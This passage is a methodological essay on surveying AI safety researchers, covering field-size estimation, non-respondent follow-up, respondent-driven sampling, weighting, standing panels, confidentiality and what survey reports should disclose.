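The estimate can also be too high. A list made up mostly of university authors would share few names with a list made up mostly of company staff, even if the field were small. Missed matches also raise the estimate. If the organiser fails to recognise 15 of the 75 people because they changed employers or spell their names differently, the estimate rises to 1,250.

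The calculation takes almost no work once the lists exist. It would be a useful check on the 2025 headcount of about 1,100 full-time posts, which was made by adding up the staff of known organisations and so has different weaknesses.

### Following up a random subset of non-respondents

For people who are on the list but ignored the invitation, an organiser can find out what some of them think by trying much harder to reach a few. Suppose 300 of 1,000 invited people answer, with an average of 35%. The organiser draws 70 of the other 700 at random and contacts them by phone, through a colleague, with a larger payment, or with a version of the survey that has only one question. If these 70 average 15%, the estimate for the whole list is

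0.3 × 35 + 0.7 × 15 = 21%

Without the follow-up, the organiser would have published 35%. Each of the 70 follow-up answers represents ten people, so it counts ten times as much as one of the original 300. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error is about three points, much smaller than the 14-point bias that the follow-up removes.

The 70 must be a random draw from everyone who didn't reply. Murphy and colleagues instead invited more people from policy organisations with low response rates, adding 20 people at each organisation where the rate was 10% or less and ten where it was between 10% and 20%. This can increase the number of answers from those organisations, but the new respondents are again people willing to reply to an ordinary invitation. Comparing respondents and non-respondents using public sources, as AI Impacts did, takes less work than a follow-up, but public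 profiles rarely include an opinion on extinction.

Paying 70 people 200 dollars each would cost 14,000 dollars and take perhaps an hour of staff time per person. For a survey as small as the 2021 one, the organiser could follow up with all 73 or so people who didn't answer instead of sampling nonrespondents.

Some of the 70 will still refuse. Suppose only 35 answer and average 15%. The correct estimate is 17.5% if the other 35 would have averaged 5%, and 24.5% if they would have averaged 25%. Both are much closer to 21% than to 35%.

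In a field where people know one another, repeated requests to take part can easily become pressure, especially if they come from a senior colleague or a funder. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires researchers to let people decide without coercion whether to take part. Following up also requires the organiser to know who has already answered, so it doesn't work for an open call.

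### Letting researchers recruit each other

*Respondent-Driven Sampling* (Heckathorn, 1997) proposed a method for surveying hidden populations, which have no sampling frame and whose members may be at risk if they publicly acknowledge belonging. Public health researchers use the method to study HIV among sex workers and drug users. AI safety researchers also have no sampling frame, although few of them need to hide what they do.

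The organiser starts with a few people they know, called seeds. Each seed answers the survey and receives a few coupons to pass to others in the field. In an online survey, the coupons could be single-use links. Those people answer and receive coupons in turn. Organisers usually pay people for recruiting as well as for answering. Each respondent also reports how many members of the field they know, because someone with many contacts is more likely to receive a coupon.

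Suppose 100 researchers answer. Half know 40 colleagues each and give an average estimate of 30%, while the other half know ten each and average 14%. The unweighted average is 22%. The usual weight is one divided by the number of contacts, so a person with ten contacts counts four times as much as a person with 40, and the weighted average is (1 × 30 + 4 × 14) / 5, or 17.2%. The adjustment can be large in real studies too. *Feasibility of Recruiting a Diverse Sample* reports a survey of men who have sex with men in Nanjing, in which nine seeds led to 430 participants and weighting by network size raised the estimated share with HIV from 4.6% to 6.6%.

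These weights are correct only if respondents choose at random among their contacts. *Bias-Variance and Breadth-Depth Tradeoffs in Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2012) warns that real studies rarely meet this condition, partly because people are more likely to recruit close friends. In AI safety, close friends often share an employer or read the same forum. Coupons first given to safety researchers might also reach few AI ethics researchers, since the two groups seldom collaborate.

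In a small field, the sample can also be too large a share of the population. Once it includes half, most well-connected people are probably in it already, and their chance of taking part is no longer four times anyone else's, so the usual weights count them too little. *Improved Inference for Respondent-Driven Sampling Data with Application to HIV Prevalence Estimation* (2010) simulated samples of 50% to 95% of the population and found that the bias grew with the sample's share. An organiser who recruited 500 of 1,000 safety researchers would be in this range.

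Results from respondent-driven sampling are also less precise than they look. *HIV Research with Men who Have Sex with Men (MSM)* cites simulations on 85 known networks of sex workers and drug users, in which the variance was typically five to ten times that of a simple random sample. With that much variance, 200 answers are only as precise as 20 to 40 from a simple random sample, and the margin of error for a percentage near 50% is between 15 and 22 points. The usual formulas would give a narrower margin because they assume that a recruit's answer depends only on the recruiter's answer. That assumption failed in all 215 school and university networks examined in *Network Structure and Biased Variance Estimation in Respondent Driven Sampling* (2013).

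In AI safety, referrals would probably work better as a way to lengthen a list. Murphy and colleagues asked the people they invited to name two others they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. The referrals added 172 invitees. Asking for people who disagree is an easy way to get names from outside a respondent's circle, though it only works if respondents know such people.

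### Weighting to known totals

Suppose half the field works at nonprofits, 30% at universities and 20% at companies, and the three groups' average answers to a question are 30%, 18% and 14%. A sample that is 60% nonprofit staff, 30% academics and 10% company staff would average 24.8%. Weighting each group to its true share lowers the average to 23.2%. The correction is small here, but it takes only an afternoon if the organiser knows the true shares.

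An organiser may also want the sample to match the field on seniority and community membership. The usual method is raking, in which the organiser adjusts the weights until the employer types match their totals, does the same for seniority and then community membership, and repeats the cycle until all three match. Raking requires only the separate totals, so the organiser doesn't need to know how many senior company engineers are effective altruists.

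Murphy and colleagues raked their panel on eight characteristics, including age, continent and employment at a leading AI lab. They took the totals from the list of people they had originally planned to invite. The table compares that list with the people who answered the panel's first survey.

| Characteristic | Original list | Respondents | Respondents after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
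| Employed at a leading AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Living in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |

The share of people affiliated with effective altruism was twice as high among respondents as on the list. Giving them less weight made no meaningful difference to the panel's overall results, which is encouraging for FRI. But most questions were about topics such as electricity use, test scores and the share of work done with AI. Effective altruists may have much the same views as other experts on those topics and still differ on existential risk. If their estimates of that risk averaged 20 points higher, doubling their share from 14% to 28% would raise the overall average by 2.8 points.

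An organiser surveying only safety researchers couldn't reuse this definition of affiliation, which Murphy and colleagues deliberately made broad. It includes people who endorse the movement or have funding ties to it, and anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. By that rule nearly every safety researcher is affiliated, so there would be no other group to weight them against.

The main obstacle to weighting is that nobody knows how many AI safety researchers belong to each group. A merged list would supply some of these totals, because an organiser can look up each person's employer and approximate seniority, but the people missing from the list may be distributed differently. Weighting also can't correct for differences between the people in a group who answered and those who didn't. Raising lab staff from 8% to 18% of a sample means counting each of them more than twice, which makes the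 estimate worse if the few who answered are unusual among their colleagues. The correction can be modest even for a group with extreme views. Cutting MIRI's weight in the 2021 survey to its 2020 share lowered the mean by only about four points.

### A standing panel

An organiser can also recruit people once and survey them repeatedly, which makes it possible to separate a change of opinion from a change in who answers. Suppose a panel of 200 safety researchers averages 20% in its first year. Fifty of them, who averaged 14%, then drop out, leaving 150 who averaged 22%. If those 150 give the same answers a year later, the published average rises to 22%, but comparing their answers in both years shows no change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that repeating questions to the same experts on the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) panel may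 help distinguish real changes in their beliefs from noise. FRI's eighth survey repeated a question from its first, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

In the panel, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. FRI expected each survey to take 30 to 40 minutes, but the experts spent a median of 44. It pays each expert $2,000 for a full year of about 12 surveys. The number of experts who completed a survey fell 23% between the first and second surveys, but only 4% between the second and third.

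Even with this payment, most people on the lists did not join. The share who did also varied with the kind of expert:

| Group | Names on the enlarged list | Joined and completed a survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

These groups reflect how the team found each person, and the 59 other panel members probably came mostly through referrals. Industry staff joined at about a third the rate of policy staff, although FRI offered both groups the same pay. A panel of safety researchers would therefore probably still have too few company staff.

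It would also be expensive, since paying 200 safety researchers at FRI's rate would cost 400,000 dollars a year before staff costs. According to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*, the foundation recommended a grant of 1,071,000 dollars over two years to help create FRI's panel. Open Philanthropy would be an awkward funder for a safety panel because it also pays for much of the field's research. Some members might worry that their answers would reach the people who decide on their grants.

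A panel also becomes outdated quickly in a growing field. At the growth rate implied by the headcounts, a panel that represents everyone today would leave out about half the field within two years. The organiser has to add newcomers every year and report their answers separately until they have taken part at least twice. Answering questions about AI every month may also make members think more about the subject than their colleagues do, so that after a few years their views differ from those of the field.

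### Keeping answers confidential

Follow-ups, weighting and panels require the organiser to link each answer to a name, or at least to an employer and a level of seniority. This is routine data protection in a large population, but in AI safety a description such as "senior, governance, works for a government, based in Asia" may fit only one or two people.

Averages can also reveal individual answers. If an organiser publishes the average of two respondents' answers, each can work out the other's. This would apply to the two people who named the Center for Human-Compatible AI in the 2021 survey if someone published their average. In a group of five, four people who shared their answers with each other could work out the fifth person's.

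Naming the people who took part makes it easier to work out who gave which answers. Saeri and colleagues list many of their panellists as authors, with their affiliations, and have made the study's data public. They collected answers anonymously and removed identifying details. But only 12 panellists said they worked for governments, so a data file that included employer type and region could narrow some answers down to one or two named people.

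The 2026 code forbids researchers from disclosing, without participants' permission, information that could identify them, alone or combined with other available information. It also directs researchers to consider what readily available AI tools can do. This matters especially for written comments from people who post essays on forums under their own names, since software may be able to match the comments to the essays by style or argument.

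As a safeguard, a university survey centre with no stake in AI safety could send the invitations and keep the file that links names to code numbers, while the organiser receives only the codes and answers. The centre could delete the file as soon as the follow-up ended, as AAPOR requires once identifiers are no longer needed. A panel carries more risk because it has to keep its file for as long as it runs.

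Another safeguard is to publish averages only for groups of ten or more, which makes individual answers much harder to work out. But it would also hide much of what readers want to know. In the 2021 survey, only the Future of Humanity Institute, with ten respondents, would have met that threshold, and the average for MIRI staff, which helped explain the results, would have been left out. Organisers can avoid some of this loss by asking respondents in advance whether their employer's average may be published, or by merging employers into larger groups such as "companies".

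### What a survey report should disclose

AAPOR's code is a good model for reports on AI safety surveys because most of its requirements add no expense. Researchers who publish results must name the sponsor, give the exact wording of the questions, and explain how they defined the population. They must also say how they contacted people, whether they paid them, and whether they weighted the responses. If they used more than one frame, they must give the number of responses from each. Under that rule, Severin Field would have had to report how many of his 111 responses came from his own fellowship and how many from conference authors.

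The code lists seven further items that researchers must supply within 30 days if asked. They include the records needed to calculate a response rate and the unweighted sizes of the subgroups behind reported results. For AI safety surveys, both belong in the original report, because a subgroup may have only seven people and readers rarely write to ask.

The invented survey from the first section could have met these standards with a short table:

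| Item | Entry for the invented survey |
|---|---|
| List used | Staff pages of 40 safety groups, 600 names; no university departments or ordinary company teams |
| Number invited | 300, drawn at random from the list |
| Number answered | 110, a response rate of 37% |
| Affiliations | 70 at nonprofits, 25 at universities, 15 at companies |
| Who sent it | The organiser, by personal email, with two reminders; the organiser's employer and funder; no gatekeepers |
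| Subgroup sizes | 65 technical researchers, 45 in policy, each number printed beside the group's average |

A reader could see from the first row that the 29% average leaves out many university and company researchers, even though the organiser cannot know that they would have averaged 14%. The row on who sent the survey should also list any gatekeepers and how many people each one contacted, with a note if the number is a guess.

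An organiser who posts a survey link on a forum can't report how many people were invited. The survey report should say so, list every place the link was posted with the dates, and give the number of responses from each. Using a separate link for each forum, newsletter or Slack workspace is enough to get these counts. Under the code, researchers should also report any checks for bots and repeat respondents, which matter most when the link is public and each response is paid.
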